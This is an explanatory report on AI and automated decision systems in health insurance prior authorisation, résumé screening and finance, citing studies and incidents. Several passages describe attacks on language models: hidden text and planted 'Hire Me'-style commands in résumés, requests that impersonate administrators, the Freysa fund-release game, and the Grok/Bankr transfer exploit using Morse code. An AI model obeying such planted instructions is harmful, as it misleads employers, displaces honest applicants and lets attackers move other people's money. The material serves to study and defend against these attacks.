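CVS's internal documents show that the company tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many requests that CVS thought should be denied. CVS labelled these "Mistake" approvals, and they were ten times as common for care after a hospital stay as for acute hospital admissions. According to a March 2022 presentation, CVS had given low priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The subcommittee's report describes no comparable search at CVS for mistaken denials.

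In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, and 30 days of home visits cost $1,907. An insurer that paid those prices would save $12,743 by wrongly sending a patient home. If 17 percent of such refusals were reversed, the average saving would still be about $10,600 before the cost of handling appeals. These estimates leave out some costs that restrain insurers. A patient who recovers badly may return to hospital at the insurer's expense, members may switch plans, and regulators may impose fines.

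Appeals can lead an insurer to correct errors for patients who are likely to appeal and neglect those who aren't. In December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag requests likely to end in an appeal. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision early. The Senate subcommittee suspected that they might concentrate on these requests and leave other wrongful denials alone. If an insurer did that, its reversal rate would fall, while patients who never appeal would still be wrongly denied coverage. This could happen without the insurer wanting any wrongful denials, if it trained and rewarded its staff and software based on the errors that appeals reveal.

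### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the program, began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI to assess requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or waste. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*.

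The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend, whereas Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews. The share can reach 25 percent, and CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. CMS added three safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, a company earns nothing on a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and poor scores for speed and accuracy reduce its pay. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that low scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A company that lost 10 percent of its pay could make up the loss by claiming about 11 percent more in savings.

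Cohen's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had sued CMS for the records. They show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a report that about 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first, and 84 percent after a physician reviewed the initial refusals. Physicians therefore overturned many of the refusals issued by the software or its operators.

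Much of the reported harm came from delay. CMS found 459 New Jersey cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the contractor had three days to decide. In Arizona, the contractor had sent no letters at all. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. A hospital survey in Washington found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight weeks for approval alone. Contractors blamed a rushed start. These failures have little to do with how well a model judges medical need, since a correct approval doesn't help a patient until the contractor sends it.

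HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the services in the six states with use in the rest of the country, before and after the launch. Use of steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the earlier level, and use of the other services fell by 19.5 percent. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The companies receive a share of the savings in both cases, unless a patient appeals and wins.

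### Who may refuse

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The law also bars health plans from using a tool that bases its result solely on group data. A coverage limit based only on how long similar patients stayed in care would break that rule, and a doctor who signs denials without opening the files would be unlikely to meet the duty to consider the patient's history. Other states have passed laws with similar aims, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

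Federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, so California's law offers little to a patient in Gene Lokken's position. CMS has its own rule for those plans, and stated in February 2024 that AI may help predict a length of stay but that the coverage decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances. The Senate subcommittee objected that CMS had not explained how an insurer should keep the prediction from influencing the person who decides. Experiments on reviewers' deference to software suggest that this influence is hard to prevent.

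### Gaming the insurer

Doctors usually want their requests approved. In April 2022 naviHealth told staff who took requests by phone, "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers to the questions." Its stated aim was to get the right patients into the right care. The instruction makes sense if the answers largely determine the result, because anyone who learns which answers lead to approval can give them.

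Doctors' offices already use language models to draft requests for coverage and appeals. A model that has an insurer's criteria can word a request so that the insurer's program is more likely to approve it, whether the case is strong or weak. Suppose 60 of 100 requests deserve approval. With hurried handwritten notes, the insurer might approve 48 of the 60 and 4 of the other 40. With requests polished by a model, it might approve 58 and 20, so false denials would fall from 12 to 2 and false approvals would rise from 4 to 20. The insurer could respond with stricter wording rules, but these would mostly hurt doctors who still write their own requests. It could instead ask laboratories directly for test results, which the doctor's wording cannot change.

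About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer, its contractor in Ohio, told CMS that it had not fully tested its software and would automatically approve every request until the system was ready.

In property insurance, the claimant often supplies the photographs. Image software can add a dent to a car, spread a water stain across a ceiling or hide an instruction like those in the cancer images. Few published studies measure how often insurers pay claims supported by altered photographs, and an insurer's own count includes only the ones it caught. The insurer can check independently by sending someone to inspect the damage, but on a small claim the visit may cost more than the fraud. This makes filing several small claims the best strategy for a dishonest claimant.

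## Hiring: language models that screen résumés

False denials are even harder to count in hiring than in insurance. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim receives a letter and can appeal, but a job applicant whom a model ranks 300th usually receives an email without a reason, or no reply, and has nobody to appeal to. The employer doesn't learn whether the rejection was a mistake either, because it never meets the people it turned away. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments and from the files of companies that sell screening software.

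### From file to shortlist

An applicant uploads a résumé, usually as a PDF. Software extracts the text and may sort it into fields such as skills, education and past jobs. A language model then judges the text against the job description. Other software ranks the applicants by these judgments, and a recruiter reads down the list until she has enough people to interview.

A recruiter has authority over every application but exercises it only over the ones she opens. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that the clients of one screening company received an average of 2,404 applications per position. Reading that many at three minutes each would take one person three working weeks.

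An employer also chooses what kind of answer to request from the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six kinds: yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of requirements, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. When the answer is yes or no, the model weighs the qualifications against each other, but with a checklist the employer can weigh them by a fixed rule.

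### Text that only software reads

Few job applicants hide instructions in their résumés, although this is the standard example in writing about prompt injection. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text that software can extract but a human reader cannot see. They flagged 2,030, about 1 percent. In more than 90 percent of these, applicants had hidden lists of skills, extra experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, often in white letters on a white page, rather than commands. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of those searched, contained an instruction such as "Hire Me".

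The detector first flags text that is smaller than 4 points, is nearly the same colour as its background, or leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then judges whether the flagged words are an attempt at manipulation or an accident. Manual checks suggested that about 86 percent of the detector's final verdicts were correct. The mistakes included watermarks and decorative text from templates. So an employer that rejected all 2,030 applicants would turn away about 280 who had probably done nothing wrong.

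The true figure could be above or below 1 percent, though Zhang and colleagues call that a conservative lower bound. Removing the false alarms lowers it to about 0.9 percent. It could also be higher, because the researchers checked only 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both this detector and a slower one had cleared. They found no hidden text in those 100, but by the rule of thumb applied to Utah's prescriptions (three divided by the number of cases), up to 3 percent of the cleared résumés could still contain some.

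Applicants were hiding keywords before employers commonly used language models, presumably to target older programs that searched for particular words. In the records that go back to 2019, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the peak and that fear of getting caught ended it, but they tested neither explanation.

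General-purpose prompt-injection detectors did badly on these résumés. In a test with 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text, PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 9,000 résumés overall. The test favours the researchers' own method, because they chose the 100 from cases that both of their detectors had caught. But PromptGuard and PromptArmor also scored low because they look for commands, and a list of programming languages is normal in an engineer's résumé.

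A model that never followed a planted command could still be fooled by a hidden list of skills, because it receives the visible and hidden skills as one text, with nothing to distinguish them. The weakness is in how the text is extracted from the résumé. An employer can fix it by extracting the text from an image of the page instead, so that the model gets roughly what a recruiter would see. This would not catch a visible lie, and very faint lettering might still get through, as it did in the attacks on cancer images.

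This evidence shows only that applicants tried hidden text. Nobody knows whether it helped any of them, because the records did not show who got an interview and the researchers chose not to try manipulated résumés on a live system.

### What one sentence can gain

Researchers can more easily test in a laboratory whether such text could help. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added one of two sentences to a résumé, neither of which added any qualification. One was the claim "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate," and the other was a command to classify the candidate as superior to all others regardless of the résumé's content.

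In some rounds all ten applicants had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In others, half had ten years and half had five. The table shows how many places a single manipulated résumé gained on average.

| Manipulated résumé | DeepSeek-V3.2, claim | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, claim | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
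| Less experienced, mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. That seems to understate the effect of the command on DeepSeek-V3.2. If the less experienced candidates normally filled the bottom five places, their average rank was 8, and a gain of 6.5 places would move the manipulated résumé to about 1.5, ahead of nearly every candidate with twice the experience.

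The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick, and was close to zero once about eight in ten did. But applicants who don't use it may still lose a lot, because a ranking has a fixed number of places and whatever one applicant gains, others lose. Suppose nine of ten equally good applicants add the sentence and all nine rank above the tenth. Each of the nine gains only half a place on average, while the tenth falls four and a half places, to the bottom. Baxi and colleagues did not measure what happened to applicants who abstained. If they do fall this far, honest applicants will feel pressure to cheat even when cheating no longer gets anyone ahead.

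The experiment covered one job, very similar résumés and two models that are no longer among the strongest, so the size of the effects would differ with other jobs, résumés or models. A gain of four places can also move an applicant from just below the cut-off onto the shortlist, but it hardly matters to someone ranked 900th.

### Missing qualifications and the order of the pile

Screening can go wrong without any cheating. For each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, Roy and colleagues wrote a résumé that met every requirement. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, which brought the total to 210. Four models that anyone can download assessed each résumé 20 times.

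The next table shows the effect of removing three required qualifications from a résumé. It gives the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the model's average score fell and the number for which the model shortlisted the résumé less often.

| Model | Lower score | Shortlisted less often |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 12 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 11 |

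The models nearly always gave the weakened résumé a lower score, but two of them seldom changed their recommendation. For the software engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. Models that filled in a checklist made a similar mistake. Their rate of detecting the removal of a required qualification ranged from 26 percent (MiniMax-M3) to 87 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

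These are false approvals, which first harm the better applicants they displace from the shortlist. Scoring applicants doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models use the scale differently. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others. An employer that changed models but kept its old pass mark could end up with a very different shortlist.

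When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second, by 58 percent for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. In groups of four, the best candidate fared best when listed last. An applicant's chances could then depend on whether the software sorts files by surname or by time of arrival. An employer can detect this by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and treating contradictory answers as a tie, but this doubles the cost.

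Roy and colleagues also changed the names on the résumés. Surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, made no statistically significant difference overall. With names common among American ethnic groups, three models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. Individual scores could still vary widely with the name. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's weakened résumé 30 points under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Other differences favoured the protected groups, so they cancelled out in the average, but individual applicants could still be put at a disadvantage.

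The résumés were synthetic, and nobody knows who would have done the job well. Experts who compared edited résumés with the originals disagreed with the intended order in about a fifth of their judgments. Some of the qualifications that the models ignored may therefore matter less than the researchers assumed.

### Exceptions, forged and real

People other than the applicant may also have a reason to interfere, such as a manager who wants a friend on the shortlist. Companies do sometimes waive a requirement, so a screener has to follow a request to waive one, but only if it comes from someone entitled to make it.

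Roy and colleagues had an ordinary user ask the models to drop a mandatory qualification for one candidate and shortlist her. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to about 6 percent when the prompt also either banned all such changes or allowed them only for users with a certain identifier. Marking the user's words by replacing the spaces between them with a symbol reduced the rate to about 1 percent. With both the identifiers and the marking, three of the four models still followed every request from a genuine administrator.

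These safeguards are also text, which the model may misread. An employer could avoid the last 1 percent by keeping exceptions out of the conversation, for instance by putting them behind a button that only administrators can use.

Requests planted in résumés were harder to stop. Some claimed that a manager had already selected the candidate, while subtler ones asked the model to accept related experience for now because someone would verify the gaps later. Roy and colleagues report that their safeguards reduced obedience from about 96 percent to below 6 percent, but their results differ by model. Without protection, three of the four models frequently complied. A simple warning that the résumé was evidence and not a source of instructions prevented every observed success against GPT-OSS-120B. A warning combined with marking greatly reduced obedience in MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nemotron-3-Ultra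 still obeyed despite both, so the 6 percent figure cannot hold for all four. A safeguard that works with one model can fail with another, and an employer would discover this only by testing the model it uses.

A recruiter might hope to spot a manipulated verdict from the reasons the model gives. Roy and colleagues compared 2,191 assessments made under attack with ordinary assessments of the same résumés. In every case, the ordinary verdict was not the one the attacker wanted. The attack reversed the verdict in 93 cases, and the stated reasons contained a new fault in all 93. The verdict held in the other 2,098 cases, and the reasons contained a new fault in only eight of them.

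Some faults are easier to notice than others. In one example, the verdict changed to a rejection while the explanation still supported shortlisting the candidate, a mismatch that software could detect. In another, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and wrote an explanation to match, so only someone who opened the résumé could see the error. A recruiter who reads only the explanation is like a physician who approves a prescription based on a chatbot's note. Biased recommendations are known to influence the recruiters who read them.

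An exception made in good faith can also leave a misleading record. If an administrator waives a requirement and the model records it as "met", a later reviewer cannot tell whether the applicant met the requirement or was excused from it as a favour.

### One screener, many employers

So far employers have made their mistakes separately. But they buy screening software from a few companies, which can build on the same few models, so many employers could end up making the same mistakes.

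Suppose a screener wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five, and a qualified woman applies to five employers. If each has its own screener and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject her is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about 0.03 percent. If all five use the same screener, and it judges her in the same way each time, the first verdict settles the other four, and the chance is 20 percent. Among 100,000 such applicants, independent screeners would shut out 32 people completely and a shared one 20,000. Yet no employer would notice a difference, because each wrongly rejects 20 percent in both cases. The total number of wrongful rejections is also the same, 100,000 out of 500,000 applications. With a shared screener they all fall on the same people.

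Applicants who cheat, however, are less likely to get past at least one employer when the employers share a screener. If a sentence hidden in a résumé works on one screener in five, it gets an unqualified applicant past at least one of five independent screeners 67 percent of the time, but past a screener shared by all five employers only 20 percent of the time. When it does work on the shared screener, it works at all five employers.

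Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models it as a choice for employers between an accurate shared ranking and a less accurate one of their own. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that sharing components is enough to make systems' outcomes more alike, even if the systems are not identical.

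Employers repeatedly rejected a job applicant, Kyle Behm, before he learned that they all used the same algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, take his story from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for such people in about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and compares their play with that of the employer's current staff. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendations. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8 percent of the applicants for a position. If ten decisions at that rate were independent, only about 0.02 percent of people would receive no recommendations.

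Most of these employers used different models. But pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against her in every application for almost a year. Applying more widely helps: when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52. An applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every employer below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

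For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect, since those applications were all for entry-level jobs and the companies screened them in different ways. The pymetrics study also does not directly cover language models or résumés. Because the researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, they could not tell how many of the 4 percent were wrongly rejected.

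### Different models, similar verdicts

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used models from ten developers to test how much an employer can avoid the problem by choosing a different model from its competitors. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for the same job, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other applicant.

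If each model had decided by coin toss, about 1 percent of applicants would have been rejected by every model. The actual share was 5.6 percent when the models had been trained only to predict text, and 17.3 percent after further training to follow instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar simulation with real résumés and job descriptions, and according to Bone and colleagues, it also found people whom every model rejected.

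However, most of this agreement seems to come from the models' improved ability to recognise the better match for the job. Ten perfect judges would all reject the weaker applicant in every pair, which would exclude half of all applicants. The exclusion rate alone is therefore a poor measure of harm.

The differences between groups are better evidence, because the researchers gave applicants in every group the same qualifications. The trained models excluded 20.1 percent of older applicants and 14.5 percent of younger ones. In eight of the ten model families, the further training had made the models less favourable to older people. An older applicant could therefore face much the same bias at employers that had bought different products. The models were fairly small and read brief profiles instead of full résumés, so the gap may be a different size in the products employers use.

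### Who is left without a job

Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about monoculture is exaggerated. The calculation with five screeners assumes that every employer takes everyone above a fixed pass mark. Employers would need more jobs to take the extra people that independent screeners let through, and using different software does not create jobs. With 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people end up without work whether or not employers share software. A candidate rejected once under a shared ranking can still be hired, because after the first employer hires its favourite, the runner-up is the next employer's first choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that, in the kind of market it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

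This is a good reply to anyone who reads the 20,000 people in the example as 20,000 extra unemployed, because someone else gets each job that a wrongly rejected applicant loses. A qualified person still faces a 20 percent chance that no recruiter will read their application, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that having an application read is worth much to someone who does not get the job.

It also matters whether the same people lose each time. Suppose the 100 candidates compete for the 90 jobs every year. With one unchanging ranking, the same ten are out of work every year. If chance reshuffled the ranking each year, a given person would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing out five years in a row. Unemployment is equally high in both cases, but long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes the next interview less likely. Real rankings would fall in between, since companies keep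 changing their algorithms.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when employers share an algorithm, because the outcomes depend on one program. The pymetrics records suggest that finding it depends on whether positions are examined together or separately. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if it selects one group less than four fifths as often as the most selected group. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants. These positions had received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended those applications at the rate of the most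 selected group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of them.

Only the vendor has the records that would reveal such a pattern across employers. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* sued a vendor of screening software rather than the employers that used it.

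## Finance: credit decisions and software that moves money

A lender learns more about its mistakes than an employer does because it sees which borrowers stop paying, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A refusal is a judgment about a person that takes effect because a bank acts on it. Other financial software can buy shares or send a payment without anyone acting on its output. A bad credit model harms applicants one at a time, whereas a program that can spend money may lose all of it before anyone notices.

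### From a score to a refusal

A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay) from what the lender knows about her, such as her income, debts and past payments. The lender chooses a threshold, the highest risk it will accept, and its staff or software turn down everyone above it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan that earns the lender £200 if the borrower repays and costs it £1,800 if the borrower defaults. The lender's model estimates a 2 percent risk of default for 400 of them, 5 percent for 300, 15 percent for 200 and 40 percent for 100. These figures are invented and assume the model's estimates are exactly right for each group.

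| Highest risk accepted | Refused, but would have repaid | Approved, but default | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 515 | 8 | £64,000 |
| 5% | 230 | 23 | £94,000 |
| 15% | 60 | 53 | £74,000 |
| 40% | 0 | 93 | £14,000 |

A higher threshold always means fewer false denials and more false approvals. If *p* is the probability of default, the lender gains on average from a loan when

(1 − *p*) × £200 > *p* × £1,800,

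which holds for any *p* below 10 percent. So it refuses the 300 people in the two riskiest groups, although 230 of them would have repaid. A more accurate model could separate some of these people from the 70 who would not, but the model has made no error in the ordinary sense. The refusals follow from a threshold that the lender chose for its own profit.

That threshold leaves out what the loan is worth to the borrower. If each repaid loan also benefits her by £150, the break-even risk rises to about 16 percent, and the 15 percent group would get loans. If each default also costs her £500, the break-even risk falls to about 13 percent, and that group would be refused. In the United States a lender must give a refused applicant its main reasons, but she would not learn from "too much debt" that the lender could reasonably have set a different threshold.

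A lender can measure its false denials by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the example, each such loan to the 15 percent group loses £100 on average, so a hundred would cost about £10,000. Without such a sample, the lender's records contain only people it approved, and a new model trained on those records learns little about anyone else.

Fraud models use thresholds too, but fraud is so rare that most of the payments they flag are honest. Suppose 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a bank's threshold catches 900 of them while flagging 1 percent of honest payments. The bank would then flag 9,990 honest payments, which is 92 percent of everything flagged. A stricter threshold might flag only 999 honest payments but catch only 600 frauds. An honest customer may wait an hour if an investigator reviews each flagged payment, but she may be unable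 to pay her rent if software freezes her account.

### Whether the name matters

A model might also treat people with identical finances differently because of their apparent race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they submitted twelve fictional files under each of 40 names chosen to suggest a race and sex. The models rated single files from 1 to 5, approved or refused them, or ranked four at a time.

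An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Before collecting any data, Vohra and Ravikiran decided that their main test would be whether the same reversal happened to Black applicants in hiring, and it did not. They made 36 comparisons between groups across all three fields, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In lending, files with names suggesting a Black applicant scored 0.045 points higher than files with names suggesting a white applicant, but this difference was not significant after the correction. The yes-or-no answers showed no detectable difference.

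The order of the files mattered about as much as the names. In a ranking of four, the file listed first gained roughly a tenth of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The gap between these figures could be due to chance, so the audit does not establish that order matters more than names.

In their hiring study, Roy and colleagues summarise the audit as finding that ties and order preferences rival the demographic effects. That is a fair description of the order preferences, but the ties are harder to interpret. When four files differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equal every time. This need not mean that the models recognised a fairness test and hid a preference, because the instructions allowed ties and the models also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. A bank that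 tests a model by submitting identical files side by side under different names will probably get only ties and learn little about how the model ranks real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this problem by spreading the names across files of different quality. Asked afterwards what these requests were for, the models described only 2 percent of them as fairness tests, compared with 89 percent of the obvious ones.

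The audit's evidence is weaker on lending than on hiring. Its loan rankings could reliably detect a penalty only if it was at least 0.13 places, about twice the size of the one in the charity study. The files were synthetic, and names were the only sign of race or sex. The order effect should matter less for loans than for jobs, because a lender usually compares each applicant with a threshold rather than with the next applicant. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that clearing a model under one format does not clear it under another. Roy and colleagues similarly treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system rather than of the model alone.

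### Where models decide and where they assist

Supervisors' reports suggest that people still make most credit decisions at European banks. The European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks in 2025, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. That November, the ECB reported that AI models support human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, where banks sometimes automate the decision. Fraud models raise alerts in real time, and investigators follow them up. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong increase in the use of AI for both credit and fraud detection between 2023 and 2024. By February 2026, more than 85 percent of large banks under European supervision used AI in some form, according to the ECB, which also said that generative and agentic AI was emerging rapidly.

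These findings cover AI in general, most of which may not involve language models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) puts foundation models, the class that includes language models, at 17 percent of AI uses in the British firms surveyed, most commonly in operations and IT, as Tech Monitor reports. About 55 percent of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The survey is old for a fast-moving field, and British regulators have been working on a new one.

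The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave a very different impression in June 2026, reporting that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The autonomy figure cannot be compared with the supervisors' findings, because an autonomous agent might refuse loans or only sort email.

On this evidence, a language model at a bank is more likely to prepare an applicant's file than to refuse the application. Small loans still deserve attention. Wrongly refusing one does less harm than wrongly refusing a mortgage, but if software decides alone, no one catches the mistake, and the applicant may have few other places to borrow.

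### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a program that used no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the loss in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the program's eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power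 Peg.

When trading began, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which now had nothing to stop it. The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power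 Peg on those as well.

The loss was about $10 million a minute. A clerk who misunderstood an order and kept buying by telephone would have made a few dozen trades before a colleague questioned him. Other investors also suffered, as some bought or sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. The episode pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It also led to the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

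The Knight case is good evidence that authority and speed can do enormous harm without any capability that a test of AI models would measure. The harm also required a fault, though a very ordinary one. The seven correctly updated servers had the same access to the market and processed their orders properly until the technicians intervened.

### The Freysa game

In November 2024, a public game called Freysa put a language model in charge of a cryptocurrency fund. The model had a tool that could transfer the money, but its instructions told it never to do so. Players paid to send it messages, trying to persuade it to release the money. The first message cost $10, the price rose 0.78 percent with each message, and 70 percent of the fees went into the fund. The model released $47,316.05 after 482 attempts by 195 players, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000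 crypto challenge* (2024). Anyone could read the game's instructions and source code beforehand, according to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent*.

One success in 482 attempts is a rate of about 0.2 percent, which would look excellent in a security test. But that one success emptied the fund, because the model's refusal was the only safeguard keeping players from the money. By the end, a message cost about $444, so another attempt was worth the price to anyone who thought their chance of winning was at least 1 in 106.

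The players knew what they were paying for, and the game had to be winnable, so Freysa does not show how often such systems fail in ordinary use. The model is also two years old. But the game does show a weakness that Knight's software did not have. Anyone who could pay for a message could search for a fault in Freysa and keep trying, whereas Knight's fault went unnoticed for years until an accident triggered it.

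The two cases also need different remedies. If Knight's losses built up evenly, disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. An emergency stop would not have helped Freysa, which transferred its fund all at once after 481 messages had failed. A better model might have resisted more messages. A rule in ordinary software that blocked all transfers would have prevented any message from releasing the money, but then no player could have won it.

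### Agents with wallets

AI agents that can make payments have lost real money. In May 2026 an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The trading service Bankr lets people place orders in ordinary language on the social network X and automatically creates a wallet for each account that interacts with its bot. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that expanded its permissions, then got Grok to decode a message in Morse code. Grok's public reply contained an order to transfer funds, and Bankr's bot carried it out. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) puts the loss at about $150,000. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* puts it at about $200,000 and quotes a developer as saying 80 percent had already been returned.

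Grok only wrote text, and decoding Morse code on request is hardly a malfunction. The money moved because Bankr's bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr did not carry that safeguard into the latest version. Knight had also disabled a safeguard by changing its software, and neither company noticed until the money was gone.

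On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and it promised to reimburse the owners. A security specialist quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) thought that someone had again exploited the connection between Grok and the bot. One victim suspected that the attacker had stolen the wallets' private keys, which would not have involved a language model.

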